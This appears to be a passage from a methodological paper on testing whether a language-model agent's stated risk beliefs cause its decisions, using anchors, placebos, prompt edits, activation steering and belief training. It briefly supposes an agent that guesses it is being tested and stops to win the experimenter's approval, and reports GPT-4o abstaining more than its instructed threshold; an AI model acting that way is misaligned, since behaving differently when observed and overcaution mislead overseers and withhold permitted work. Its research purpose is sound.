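Mediation analysis and instrumental variables would attribute different shares of the 9-point effect in the migration data to the belief. Suppose that, among runs with the same anchor, the stopping rate is half a point higher for each extra point of stated risk. A mediation analysis would multiply this by the 12-point first stage, attribute 6 of the 9 points to the belief and call the other 3 a direct effect of the anchor. But stated risk was not randomised among runs with the same anchor, so confounding can distort the half-point figure. The Wald estimate attributes all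 9 points to the belief, which is correct only if the anchor has no direct effect. Both estimates are worth reporting because they depend on different assumptions.

With a model, the belief and the decision can also be measured in separate conversations, so that the stated number can't affect the decision. This works because the Wald estimate needs only the average belief and the average decision in each group. In the example, the agent states its risk just before deciding, so the slope of 0.75 includes any effect of the written number. Running the experiment both ways and comparing the slopes would show how large that effect is.

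### Comparing the slope with a human one

The figure of 0.75 is an effect on a choice, while the ABCD estimates of 0.54 and 0.23 are effects of recession beliefs on other expectations, so they aren't directly comparable even though all three are in points per point. The donation estimates use a logarithmic scale and can't be compared with a stopping rate at all.

A proper comparison needs people to read the same tickets, state a risk and decide whether to stop. Two thousand people who each answered one ticket with one anchor would reproduce the design exactly. Random noise in their answers would distort a comparison of correlations, but it wouldn't distort this one because it averages out in the first stage.

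The anchors don't have to be the same for people and the model. It matters more that they move beliefs over a similar range, since the slope between 18% and 30% may differ from the slope between 40% and 55%. The slopes for people and the model could also differ because the anchors shift their beliefs about different tickets. Calculating both slopes separately for each type of ticket would help to rule this out.

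Even a well-designed comparison may be inconclusive. Suppose the human slope is 0.30 (standard error 0.25) and the model's is 0.75 (standard error 0.24). The difference is 0.45, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.22 to 1.12 if the two estimates are independent. Detecting a difference that large with 80% probability would take about 4.6 times as much data, or roughly 230 tickets and 9,000 people.

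## How a prompt can change the decision without changing the belief

In the migration experiment, switching from the 5% anchor to the 60% anchor raised the average stated risk by 12 percentage points and the share of runs that stopped by 9 percentage points. Dividing 9 by 12 gives the effect of the belief only if the anchor changed decisions only through the belief. This assumption, the exclusion restriction, is harder to defend for a model than for a person.

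*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a survey study of employers' plans for AI, argues that a violation is unlikely because respondents probably won't come across other information in the short time they take to finish. With a model, the treatment itself can cause a violation, because the anchor stays in the context and the computation that produces "stop" or "proceed" can draw on every earlier word, including "60%". The number can therefore affect the decision whether or not it first affects the risk that the agent states.

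Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues argue that asking for the belief after the anchor addresses the worry that a prompt may activate the wrong idea. The answer shows whether the belief changed, but not whether anything else did.

Violations are easier to look for in a model than in a person, because a researcher can't make a person forget a number but can delete it from a model's context, or attach it to a different quantity, and run the same ticket again.

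### Zheng's investment experiment

Zheng's investment experiment is the clearest case of a prompt that changed decisions much more than beliefs. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4, each completed 100 blocks of six trials. In every trial, the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. For the whole block, the stock was either good, with a 75% chance of paying $10 in each trial, or bad, with a 25% chance. The model wasn't told which type of stock it had, but it was shown the stock's payoff after each trial and could learn from it.

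Before each choice, the model received a randomly selected image and described the events or memories the image brought to mind. The 691 images ranged from happy scenes to a murder, and ten volunteers rated how pleasant each was. The instructions said the images had no connection to the investment. After choosing and seeing the payoff, the model stated the probability that the stock was good.

If that probability is p, the stock pays $10 with a probability of 0.25 + 0.5p, so its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. This is more than the bond's $3 only if p is above 80%. The models chose the stock in 46% of trials, far more often than their stated beliefs justified. Telling them to base the choice only on their stated probability didn't eliminate the difference.

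Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by pleasantness. Moving up one group raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. Multiplying by ten gives the paper's headline figure of 16.8 points, but the top group is only nine steps above the bottom one, so the difference between them is about 15 points. The stated probability rose by 0.03 points per group, or about 0.3 points from the bottom group to the top, which is well within the margin of error.

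A researcher who used the images as an instrument would divide their effect on choice (16.8 points) by their effect on belief (0.3 points) and conclude that each extra percentage point of belief makes a model 56 points more likely to choose the stock. Two extra points would then take it from never choosing the stock to always choosing it. In Zheng's ordinary regression, each extra point of belief is associated with an increase of only about one point in the likelihood of choosing the stock.

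The first stage here has an F-statistic of about 0.5, so a researcher who ran the usual check would not report the Wald estimate of 56. The Anderson-Rubin method copes with weak instruments, but it would also mislead here because it assumes exclusion, as the Wald estimate does. If the errors in the first-stage and reduced-form estimates are independent, the method rules out every slope between about −29 and 14, including both zero and the ordinary regression's result. A researcher who tested only the reduced form would conclude with great confidence that the belief affects the choice, when the images had mostly affected the choice in some other way.

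### When Zheng asked for the belief first

The models in the main experiment stated their probability after they had chosen and seen the payoff, so any effect of the image on the belief could have faded by then. Zheng also ran the experiment in the reverse order, asking for the probability straight after the image. Moving up ten groups then raised the stated probability by 3.8 points. Zheng counts this version among the checks that confirm the main result, but acknowledges that the images affected beliefs in it.

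A strong instrument can still give a badly wrong estimate. The F-statistic in this version is about 52, so the images are a strong instrument. But if they moved choices as much as before, the Wald estimate would be 4.4, more than four times the ordinary regression estimate.

The estimated 3.8-point rise in belief may be too low, because Zheng's regression holds the model's choice constant even though the choice came after the belief. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, avoids a similar mistake. It pools the cases in which a model followed a misleading cue with those in which it resisted, because separating them would mean conditioning on something the cue had affected. Removing Zheng's control for choice raises the estimate to about 6.5 points. If each one-point rise in belief changes choice by about one point, belief would account for 4 to 7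 points of the 16.8-point effect on choice, and most of the effect would still not depend on the change in belief.

What the models recalled may explain the rest. A picture of a joyful man beside a pile of money led one model to recall Apple's past share performance, and it chose the stock. Among models shown the same image, those that described it more positively chose the stock more often. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Zheng randomised the images but not the descriptions, and whatever made a description positive could also have made the model take more risk. The images also did more than hint at the stock market, since pictures of terrorism had a larger estimated effect than pictures of financial markets (3.1 points per group compared with 2.2), although the paper reports that financial markets had the strongest effect.

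Zheng concludes that the images changed how models turned beliefs into choices. An earlier version of the paper, *Memory and Generative AI* (2025), attributed the effect to a change in risk preferences instead. Under either explanation, the images affected choices other than through beliefs, which violates the exclusion restriction.

Over ten groups, the images raised stock choices by about 24 points in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models but by only about 3 points in the newer GPT-5.4 models. The effect may be smaller still in current models. But a model that ignores irrelevant images may still react directly to an anchor, because a question about data loss is much more relevant to a migration than a picture of a basketball player is to an investment.

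### How an anchor could bypass the belief

The migration agent may take the number as a hint from the user. Exclusion still holds if the hint only changes the agent's estimate of the risk, but it fails if the agent infers that a user who asks about a 60% risk wants it to stop.

Models treat numbers in a prompt as advice. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to set the price of a new T-shirt. Claude's typical price was $65. A suggestion of $78 raised its average by $5.17 when it came from an intern, $8.46 when it came from the consultancy McKinsey, and $8.53 when it was attributed only to "a previous analysis", so a number doesn't need an impressive source to influence Claude. GPT-5.4 Mini raised its price by $11 to $12 after a $70 suggestion, regardless of who made it.

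Asking about a 60% chance of losing customer records may also make the agent more cautious than asking about a 5% chance, even if it considers both figures wrong. Mentioning data loss could itself make the agent more cautious, but that can't create a difference between the groups because both versions of the ticket mention it.

The anchor may also shift related beliefs, such as how many records the agent expects to lose. In one of Cohen and Hage-Youssef's conversations, Claude recommended pricing a shirt at $48 and described it as a premium basic. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, Claude adopted that price and called the shirt a luxury product.

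An agent that guesses it is in an experiment may stop because it expects the experimenter to reward caution. The group asked whether a routine migration has a 60% chance of losing data may be more suspicious than the other group, because few people would ask that question. A false risk report can create the same difference between groups.

Finally, the agent may choose an action because it fits the number it has just written. This is part of the effect of the stated number, so it violates exclusion only if the researcher is trying to measure the effect of the internal assessment. Models differ in how firmly they stick to a number. When Cohen and Hage-Youssef challenged a price and suggested one about 20% above or below the model's usual price, Claude switched to the suggestion in at least 97% of conversations, and GPT-5.4 Mini in 26% to 32%. But a model that changes its number when a user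 objects may still act consistently with that number if left unchallenged.

The agent's written answer to the comparison question could have the opposite effect. The agent will usually write that the risk is "higher" than 5% or "lower" than 60%. If it then acts consistently with that answer, it will stop more often after the low anchor. A direct effect can therefore make the slope too small as well as too large.

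### Placebo anchors

A placebo anchor attaches the same number to an unrelated quantity. The researcher could ask whether the share of the company's staff working from home is above or below 5% (or 60%), and then ask for the risk of data loss and the decision as before.

Suppose the stated risk is the same after both placebos, but the share of runs that stop rises from 35% to 38%. The number has changed decisions by 3 points without changing the stated belief. If it has the same direct effect in the real question, only 6 of the original 9 points came from the belief, and the corrected slope is

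(9 − 3)/12 = 0.5.

This correction assumes that the direct effect is the same size in both questions and that it adds to the effect of the belief. But the two effects might overlap. For example, the placebo might make the agent stop in 3% of runs, but a higher risk estimate would also have made it stop in all of those runs. The belief alone would then have produced the full 9 points, so the original slope of 0.75 would be right and the correction would make it less accurate.

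The real question could also have a larger direct effect than the placebo. A placebo about working from home can detect a general influence of large numbers, but it gives no hint about the migration, doesn't make data loss more vivid and doesn't change how many records the agent expects to lose. A second placebo about an unrelated danger, such as the chance of a power cut at another office, would capture more of the effect of alarming questions, but still not the effect of a hint about the migration.

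A placebo may also have its own effects, because a question about working from home is out of place in a migration ticket. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that any edit to a prompt changes both the variable of interest and the words that express it, and recommends comparing the result with the effect of harmless edits. If neutral rewordings of the ticket also change the stopping rate by about 3 points, the placebo result may have little to do with the number.

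The correction makes the estimate much less precise. The 9-point difference had a standard error of 2.8 points. If the placebo difference has the same standard error and the two are independent, the remaining 6-point difference has a standard error of 4 points. The 95% interval for the corrected slope is then about −0.15 to 1.15. An 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect would require roughly 175 tickets instead of 50. The 3-point placebo effect isn't statistically significant either, but that is no reason to treat it as zero.

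### Tickets on which the belief can't move

Another test uses the original question where it can't change the belief. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) gives the example of randomised reminder letters as an instrument for installing smart meters. If the letters affect the outcome even when nobody can install a meter, they must work in some other way, such as by including tips on saving energy. The paper adds that this finding is not evidence about other possible violations, such as one involving landlords' renovations.

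For the migration agent, the researcher could run a simulation that corrupts records in exactly 25% of runs and state this in the ticket. The agent should then report 25% after either anchor. If the 60% anchor still makes it stop more often, the anchor affects the decision directly. Unlike a placebo, this test also measures the effect of any hint or alarm that comes from asking about data loss. But an agent that knows the risk may pay less attention to hints, so the direct effect could be larger on ordinary tickets.

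A pilot with many anchors may provide the same test without changing the tickets. If the agent's stated risk stays flat across a range of anchors, as people's recession estimates did, two anchors within that range shouldn't lead to different decisions.

### Measuring related beliefs

To find out whether the anchor shifts other beliefs, the researcher can ask about them in separate conversations that contain the same comparison question. For the migration agent, useful questions include how many records a failure would destroy, how bad that would be and whether the backup would work. The researcher should ask for some answers in words, so that one percentage doesn't influence another.

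Suppose the anchor raises the probability of a loss by 12 points and the expected share of records lost in a failure by 5. The researcher has one instrument for two beliefs and can't tell how much of the 9-point effect came from each. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in experiments where people talk to AI systems. A conversation has several features, and the exclusion restriction may fail if the researcher has too few instruments for them.

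A second anchor, attached to the share of records lost, could solve this. Suppose it raises the expected share by 20 points, the probability by 3 points and the stopping rate by 9 points. If b is the effect of the probability and s is the effect of the expected share, then

12b + 5s = 9

3b + 20s = 9.

The solution is b = 0.6 and s = 0.36, so the original slope of 0.75 overstated the effect of the probability. The calculation assumes that the effects are additive and the same on every ticket. It also assumes that the anchors change no other relevant belief, which a researcher can check only for the beliefs they think to ask about.

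### Leaving out the belief question

The researcher can also leave out the request for a risk estimate, so the agent answers the comparison question and then decides. The first stage then has to come from separate runs in which the agent states the risk but makes no decision.

If the difference in stopping is still 9 points, the anchor works even when the agent doesn't write down an estimate, so consistency with a written number can't explain the result. If the difference falls to 5 points, consistency may explain the other 4. But the agent may also assess the risk less thoroughly when nobody asks for an estimate, which would leave the anchor less to change. Neither result shows whether the remaining effect passes through the agent's internal assessment or goes directly from the anchor to the decision.

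### Using a fresh conversation

The researcher can remove the anchor by starting a fresh conversation with only the scenario and the stated number. They take the number from each original run, add a sentence such as "An earlier assessment put the risk at 30%" to the ticket, and ask for a decision. The numbers still average 18% in one group and 30% in the other, but the prompt no longer includes the 5% or 60% anchor.

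If the difference in stopping shrinks from 9 points to 4, the slope is 4/12, or about 0.33. Because the anchor can't affect these decisions directly, a real 4-point difference must come from the numbers. Telling the agent about a higher estimate is therefore enough to make it stop more often.

The other 5 points may also have come from a change in belief. In the original conversation, the anchor may have led the agent to think of ways the migration could fail, which would have raised its internal assessment of the risk and given it a reason to stop. The fresh conversation includes the number but not those thoughts, so the agent forms its own assessment of the ticket and may give little weight to an estimate from elsewhere. With 50 tickets, the 5-point drop could also easily be due to chance.

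The 4 points are also not a minimum for the effect of the belief, because an agent may defer more to an outside estimate than to its own. The effect of an estimate can also depend on how the prompt describes its source. In Cohen and Hage-Youssef's study, the $78 suggestion raised Claude's price by $4.58 when the prompt attributed it to a language model and by $8.53 when the prompt attributed it to "a previous analysis". A researcher should try several descriptions before interpreting the size of the drop.

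Even if the difference had stayed at 9 points, the anchor could have affected the decision directly in the original conversation, while extra deference produced the same difference in the new one. The test shows clearly whether a supplied number changes the decision, but it gives only indirect evidence about how the anchor worked originally.

### Comparing several instruments

If two instruments both satisfy exclusion and the belief has the same effect everywhere, they should give the same slope apart from chance. The researcher could compare the slope from the anchor with the slope from a real difference in the connection's error rate. If the anchor gives 0.75 and the error rate gives 0.4, at least one of them may be affecting decisions directly. But the slopes could also differ because the two instruments change beliefs about different tickets or over different ranges of risk.

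Agreement between two instruments is less informative if both could have the same flaw. Suppose a second pair of anchors, 10% and 80%, raises the stated risk by 16 points and the stopping rate by 12. The slope is again 0.75. But if the anchors' direct effect accounts for 3 of the 9 points by which the original pair raised the stopping rate, and 4 of the 12 for the new pair, the true slope is 0.5 in both cases.

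If the first instrument is an anchor, an error rate is a better second one than a reviewer's estimate. The error rate is a fact about the migration rather than a number someone chose to mention. The agent could take both the anchor and the reviewer's estimate as hints to stop.

### Reporting a range when exclusion is doubtful

The researcher can report how the result depends on the size of the direct effect. If the anchor directly raises the stopping rate by d points, the slope is

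(9 − d)/12.

| Assumed direct effect | Slope | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 1.00 | 0.54 to 1.46 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.29 to 1.21 |
| 3 points | 0.50 | 0.04 to 0.96 |
| 6 points | 0.25 | −0.21 to 0.71 |
| 9 points | 0 | −0.46 to 0.46 |

These intervals leave out any error in the first stage and in the assumed direct effect. The interval for a direct effect of 3 points is therefore narrower than the earlier one, which included error in the placebo estimate.

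The placebo result can help set a plausible range for the direct effect. A researcher might decide in advance to allow for a direct effect between zero and twice the placebo effect, since the real question could also act as a hint. This gives slopes from 0.25 to 0.75, or from −0.21 to 1.21 after allowing for chance. If the agent might also act on its own answer to the comparison question, the range should include negative direct effects.

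If the prompt's direct effect on the decision were 9 points, three times the placebo estimate, the slope would fall to zero. A direct effect of only 3.5 points would be enough for the 95% interval to include zero. The data therefore support an effect of the belief only if the direct effect is at most slightly larger than the placebo estimate.

More runs would narrow the intervals but leave the bias unchanged. The bias is the direct effect divided by the first stage, which is how far the anchors move the stated risk. A direct effect of 3 points adds 0.25 to the slope when the anchors move the stated risk by 12 points, but would add almost 1.4 if they moved it by only 2.2. Finding a prompt that moves the belief further therefore helps more than running a weak one thousands of times, provided the direct effect grows by a smaller factor than the first stage.

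## Changing the stated number, the reasoning or the activations directly

Researchers can replace the risk that the migration agent has stated, edit its reasoning, change its activations or retrain it, and then check whether its decision changes. They can't make equivalent edits to a survey respondent's answers or brain activity. These methods don't require a question about a 60% risk, so they avoid the hints that an anchor may give. But each one also disturbs things other than the belief.

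### Overwriting the stated number

The researcher lets the agent state a risk of 25%, pauses it, changes the figure to 5% and lets it continue to its decision. If a coin toss determines which runs to edit, any systematic difference in decisions between edited and unedited runs comes from the number, because the text before it stays the same. This shows whether the stated number affects the decision without requiring an instrumental variable.

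Changing the stated number doesn't show whether the agent's internal assessment affects the decision. That assessment may also change, because the agent reads the edited "5%" as it continues and may start to treat the migration as safer. The measured effect includes any such change. It is therefore useful to a developer who wants to know what happens if a checker corrects the agent's figure, but it is little evidence of how an agent decides when nobody corrects its figure.

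An edit can also contradict the text around it. If the agent has just written that about one migration in four fails, it may ignore the 5% as a slip or suspect that somebody tampered with the conversation. To avoid this, the researcher can use figures the agent gave in other runs of the same ticket, although these may cover a narrow range. As a control, the researcher can change an unrelated number, such as how many tables the database has. If that also changes decisions, the editing itself has an effect.

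Overwriting can also help explain an anchor's effect. Suppose the researcher sets the stated risk to 24% in every run, whichever anchor the agent saw, and the difference in stopping falls from 9 points to 6. About 3 points depended on the figure the agent wrote. The other 6 could have come through the agent's internal assessment or directly from the anchor, and overwriting can't separate the two.

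Studies that put a belief into the prompt provide some related evidence. Sobotka and colleagues found that this changed models' choices in games a great deal, but in Mannekote and colleagues' trust game, models followed altered predictions poorly. However, a model may weigh a figure in the prompt differently from one in its own answer.

### Editing the written reasoning

Editing an agent's reasoning changes the text it can draw on before it states a number. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal on a grid drawn in text, collecting a key to open a door on the way. At each step, it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. To find out which move it favoured partway through its reasoning, the researchers interrupted it and made it choose immediately.

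Researchers pasted the reasoning from one decision under the prompt for another, in which the model had chosen a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60–67% to the move that had originally followed the pasted reasoning, and 13–17% to the move it had originally chosen for that prompt. The result was similar whether they pasted the first tenth of the reasoning or the first nine-tenths.

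They also added a short passage ending with "the correct move here is" and the model's second choice. The model always switched to the suggested move if it had given less than 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made. Even when it had given that move at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral passage that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mostly from the passage's content.

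The effects are large, but the added passage recommends an action and makes no claim about the grid. The equivalent for the migration agent would be "the correct move here is to stop", which would reveal nothing about its risk belief. The pasted reasoning included the model's account of its surroundings, but it also included the moves the model was considering. Because the model had to choose immediately, the results don't show whether it would have corrected itself with more time.

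A better test for the migration agent would use the reasoning from two of its own runs on the same ticket, one that led to a stated risk of 15% and one that led to 35%. The researcher would cut off each run's reasoning before any mention of stopping or proceeding, paste one of the two at random into a new run, and let the agent continue. This would test whether reasoning that raises the agent's risk assessment also changes its decision. But the two may differ in other ways, since the reasoning from the 35% run may also describe a worse loss, or describe the same loss more vividly.

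Okcu and colleagues also found that the model's preferred move usually stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. In the decisions where the text clearly committed to a move, the preference had typically settled 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. If the migration agent behaves similarly, it may already have chosen to stop by the time it writes "25%", and could fit the number to that choice. Overwriting the number could still change the decision, since a single passage often changed moves that the model strongly favoured.

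When the model's preferred move changed, its answers about the grid rarely changed too. The researchers repeatedly asked it whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. At least one of these six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of 682 changes of move. However, the questions covered only the model's immediate situation, so a new belief about the route to the goal could still have caused the changes of move.

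### Steering confidence

Activation steering changes the agent's internal state without changing the text, so it can test whether the agent's assessment affects its decision. The largest effect comes from a four-phase study by Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

In phase 1, models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave its chosen answer and rescaled it to roughly match how often such answers were right. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

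In phase 2, the models received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. A rise of ten percentage points in its phase 1 confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Question difficulty added little to the prediction of abstention once the analysis included confidence.

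The verbal ratings also predicted abstention in all four models in the main analysis, even after accounting for the probabilities. The researchers left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained too rarely. The conversation in which the model decided did not include the rating, so the rating can't have caused the decision. The rating probably reflects an internal state that also influences abstention, but this part of the evidence is only a correlation.

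Phase 3, the steering experiment, used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it did so only slightly. They averaged its activations in each group and subtracted one average from the other to get a "high-confidence" direction. They then added or subtracted a small amount of this direction while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

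Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering toward high confidence. General damage to the model would not easily explain why steering in opposite directions had opposite effects.

In phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds made GPT-4o abstain more, but its phase 1 confidence predicted its choices about as strongly as the threshold did. GPT-4o was also more cautious than instructed. With 80% confidence and a threshold of about 46%, it should have answered, but it was equally likely to abstain. Varying the threshold changes the rule for acting on confidence, as telling the migration agent to seek approval at 10% risk would.

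Phase 3 is strong evidence that something in Gemma's activations controls whether it abstains, but it is less clear that this is confidence. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by how strongly Gemma preferred its answer to abstaining, so the groups also differed in their average probability of abstaining, which was 12% in the high-confidence group and 27% in the other. The direction may therefore include a tendency to choose the fifth option, abstaining, regardless of Gemma's confidence in the other four. Kumaran and colleagues built the direction from phase 2 to capture the form of confidence Gemma uses when it can abstain. A direction built from phase 1, where Gemma could not abstain, would be a cleaner test of confidence.

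### What mediation analysis adds

Kumaran and colleagues tried to answer this question with mediation analysis. In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies the intervention's effect on an intermediate variable, the mediator, by the change in the outcome associated with each unit of the mediator among runs that received the same intervention. Subtracting this product from the intervention's total effect on the outcome gives the direct effect.

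The mediation analysis used two mediators. One was the shift in confidence, defined as the rise in the probability of the best real answer minus the rise in the probability of abstaining. The other was the shift in policy, or how much more or less likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. One unit of steering changed the log odds of abstaining by −0.82 in total. The effect through confidence was −0.55, the effect through policy was −0.22 and the direct effect was −0.32.

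Kumaran and colleagues report that confidence accounts for 67.1% of the effect and policy for 26.2%. But the confidence, policy and direct effects add up to −1.09, about a third more than the total effect. They note that parts measured in log odds don't sum exactly. Dividing each part by −1.09 gives about 50% for confidence, 20% for policy and 30% for the direct effect, so the two-thirds figure for confidence is only approximate.

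A more serious problem is that the first mediator is almost the same as the outcome. Gemma chose whichever of the five options had the highest probability, so it abstained when abstaining was more probable than the best real answer. The mediator measures how much steering changed the gap between those two probabilities. It would therefore account for much of the effect even if steering had made abstaining more likely without changing how Gemma assessed the four real answers.

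Kumaran and colleagues make a similar point about phase 4. They found that the probabilities GPT-4o gave in that phase already reflected the instructed threshold, so they used its phase 1 confidence instead. The same solution would work for Gemma. They could steer it on the phase 1 questions, where it can't abstain, and measure how its confidence changes.

Mediation analysis also assumes that, among runs with the same steering, nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome. Nobody can test this assumption, and assigning the steering at random doesn't guarantee that it holds.

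For example, suppose that steering the migration agent raises its stated risk by 10 points and separately raises its stopping rate by 15 points, and that its risk assessment has no effect on whether it stops. Suppose also that when the agent happens to think about missing backups, it both states a higher risk and stops more often, so among runs with the same steering, each extra point of stated risk goes with a 1.5-point rise in the stopping rate. The analysis multiplies 10 by 1.5 and attributes all 15 points to the risk assessment, when it should attribute none.

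The paper assumes, among other things, that nothing confounds the relationship between steering and abstention, which is easy to satisfy when the experimenter sets the steering. Confounding between confidence and abstention is harder to rule out. The researchers checked one likely confounder, question difficulty, and confidence still accounted for about 71% of the effect, but they can't check for confounders they haven't thought of.

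### A steering vector as an instrument

A researcher can avoid confounding of the mediator by treating the steering as an instrument. Suppose they steer the migration agent towards low risk in a random half of runs and towards high risk in the rest. In the low-risk group, the average stated risk is 15% and the agent stops in 20% of runs. In the high-risk group, these figures are 35% and 60%. The Wald estimate is 40/20, or 2, so each extra percentage point of stated risk makes the agent two percentage points more likely to stop.

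This is correct only if the vector satisfies the exclusion restriction. The same condition applies to an anchor, but a vector can violate it in more ways. The vector may also encode a general preference for cautious options, how bad the loss would be, or a tendency to write to the user before acting. If the vector directly raises the share of runs that stop by 25 points, the true slope is (40 − 25)/20, or 0.75.

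Trying several steering strengths won't reveal the problem, just as trying a second pair of anchors wouldn't, because the direct effect may shrink along with the effect on the belief. Abstention in Gemma changes smoothly with steering strength, but that is compatible with a large direct effect.

How the researcher builds the vector matters more. They could compare the agent's activations when it reads about safe migrations with those when it reads about dangerous ones, using a task that involves no choice, such as summarising a report. The vector would then be less likely to contain a tendency to stop. They could also test whether the vector directly affects the agent's decisions on tickets that state the exact risk. A strong vector might override even a stated risk, so the researcher should still ask the agent how risky it believes the migration is.

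Steering can move the belief further than an anchor can, and it adds no text that the agent could take as a hint. The researcher can also steer along a random direction by the same amount, to rule out general disruption as the cause of a changed decision.

### Steering towards the rejected answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) steered models' beliefs about facts. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. Some questions contained a false claim, such as that George Auriol had worked in London (he worked in Paris). Others asked which of two people or things a pronoun referred to.

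They treated an answer as a belief if they could read it from the model's activations. To read an answer, they copied an activation into a separate run of the same model that began "Sure, I'll tell you about", and checked whether the continuation mentioned the answer. The belief they could read more often while the model reasoned tended to match its final answer.

To test causation, researchers found an activation that contained the rejected answer and added it at every tenth token for the rest of the reasoning, stopping before the final answer. This moved the model's scores for the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer being strengthened, compared with 50% expected by chance. These figures include cases where the final answer did not change.

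The experiment also doesn't separate a belief from the words that express it. An activation that contains "London" may make the model more likely to write "London" without making it believe that Auriol worked there. The researchers showed earlier that mentioning a false answer strengthened its representation less than asserting it did, but that comparison used prompts, not steering. The model also kept writing its reasoning during steering, so the activations could have changed the answer by changing that text. The first problem doesn't arise with the migration agent, because "high risk" and "stop" are different words.

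The same study provides evidence that internal states affect reports. The models saw 30 questions, each labelled with how strongly one of the two beliefs was present in their activations, and had to predict the label for new questions. Strengthening the false answer inside Gemma, without changing the text, raised the share of factual questions for which it predicted a "high" label for that answer from 17% to 47%. The effect was weaker in Llama and disappeared in Llama's pronoun task. A model's report can therefore depend on the state the researcher changes. An experiment with the migration agent would need this dependence to have a first stage.

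### When steering has little effect

A researcher can find a belief in a model's activations without being able to use it to control the model. The most relevant test is *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026), because it measured risk-taking. People tend to take more risks after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of a share they hold, than after one they have settled by selling. Economists call this the realisation effect.

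Walsh and Barkett first gave several models stories about gains and losses and asked how much they would bet next. The models bet more after larger settled losses, whereas people usually become more careful.

They then used 756 pairs of prompts to find a direction in Gemma 3 4B's activations that distinguished settled outcomes from open ones, including on new prompts. Bets were 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation along this direction. After adjusting for features such as the topic and the amount of money involved, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant, so most of the correlation came from confounding.

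Steering along the direction barely changed the model's answers. The researchers used 648 prompts about casinos and investments, which asked for a bet of 1 to 1,000 francs and a preferred level of risk from 1 to 5. The median change in both was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "settled" or towards "open", whereas a real effect of the belief would depend on which way they steered.

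Walsh and Barkett conclude that Gemma represents whether an outcome is settled but doesn't rely on that representation when it bets. However, their own check suggests that the steering hardly changed whether Gemma judged outcomes to be settled. When they asked Gemma to classify each story as settled or open, strong steering towards "settled" raised the share it called settled from 14.0% to only 19.8%, and strong steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. This is a weak first stage, in instrumental-variable terms, so the lack of an effect on bets is uninformative. Although the check is flawed, since it used a slightly different direction and some prompts repeated the instructions, it doesn't show that the steering worked.

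Steering also disrupted the answer format. At each steering strength, only 473 to 483 of the 648 prompts produced usable answers both with and without steering. Discarding the other prompts could bias the comparison, as discarding refusals could in an anchoring experiment.

Okcu and colleagues had a similar result in their grid. They could use the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning to predict fairly well how decided the model was. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations in those 12 tokens with ones from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

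The two kinds of edit weren't equivalent, so this doesn't show that text controls the model and activations don't. The steering changed at most 12 tokens, while the reasoning typically ran to about 1,500, and the model could still draw on the rest. The added passage also named the move, whereas the researchers had to guess which direction in the activations represented it. They could read how decided the model was, but they may not have found which move it had decided on. Okcu and colleagues accept that the information may still influence the move, and that they know only that these particular edits didn't control it.

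### Training a belief in

The deepest intervention changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) trained ten open-weight models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote the reactions from the viewpoint of someone with one of six beliefs, for example that they were incapable or that they were capable. Each version of a model learned from about 340 reactions, which hardly ever named the belief.

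The researchers tested the models with a questionnaire written by clinicians, which described 96 situations and gave six possible responses to each, one for each belief. On types of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how to explain a setback, the models chose the response that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Versions trained on neutral reactions didn't show this shift.

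The belief also affected behaviour. The researchers gave three of the models factual questions with the option to answer "I don't know". Versions trained to believe they were incapable chose that option 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more often than versions trained to believe they were capable. Without the option, the two versions got almost the same number of questions right, so they had about the same knowledge. On questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" version was still 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to say it didn't know.

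This tests whether a lasting change in what a model represents about itself changes what it does, while allowing its reports to change too. However, the training may have changed more than the belief. A model that has learned to write like someone who lacks confidence may say "I don't know" because such people say it, without judging that it is likely to be wrong. The comparison is also between two trained versions, so part of the difference could come from the "capable" one answering too readily.

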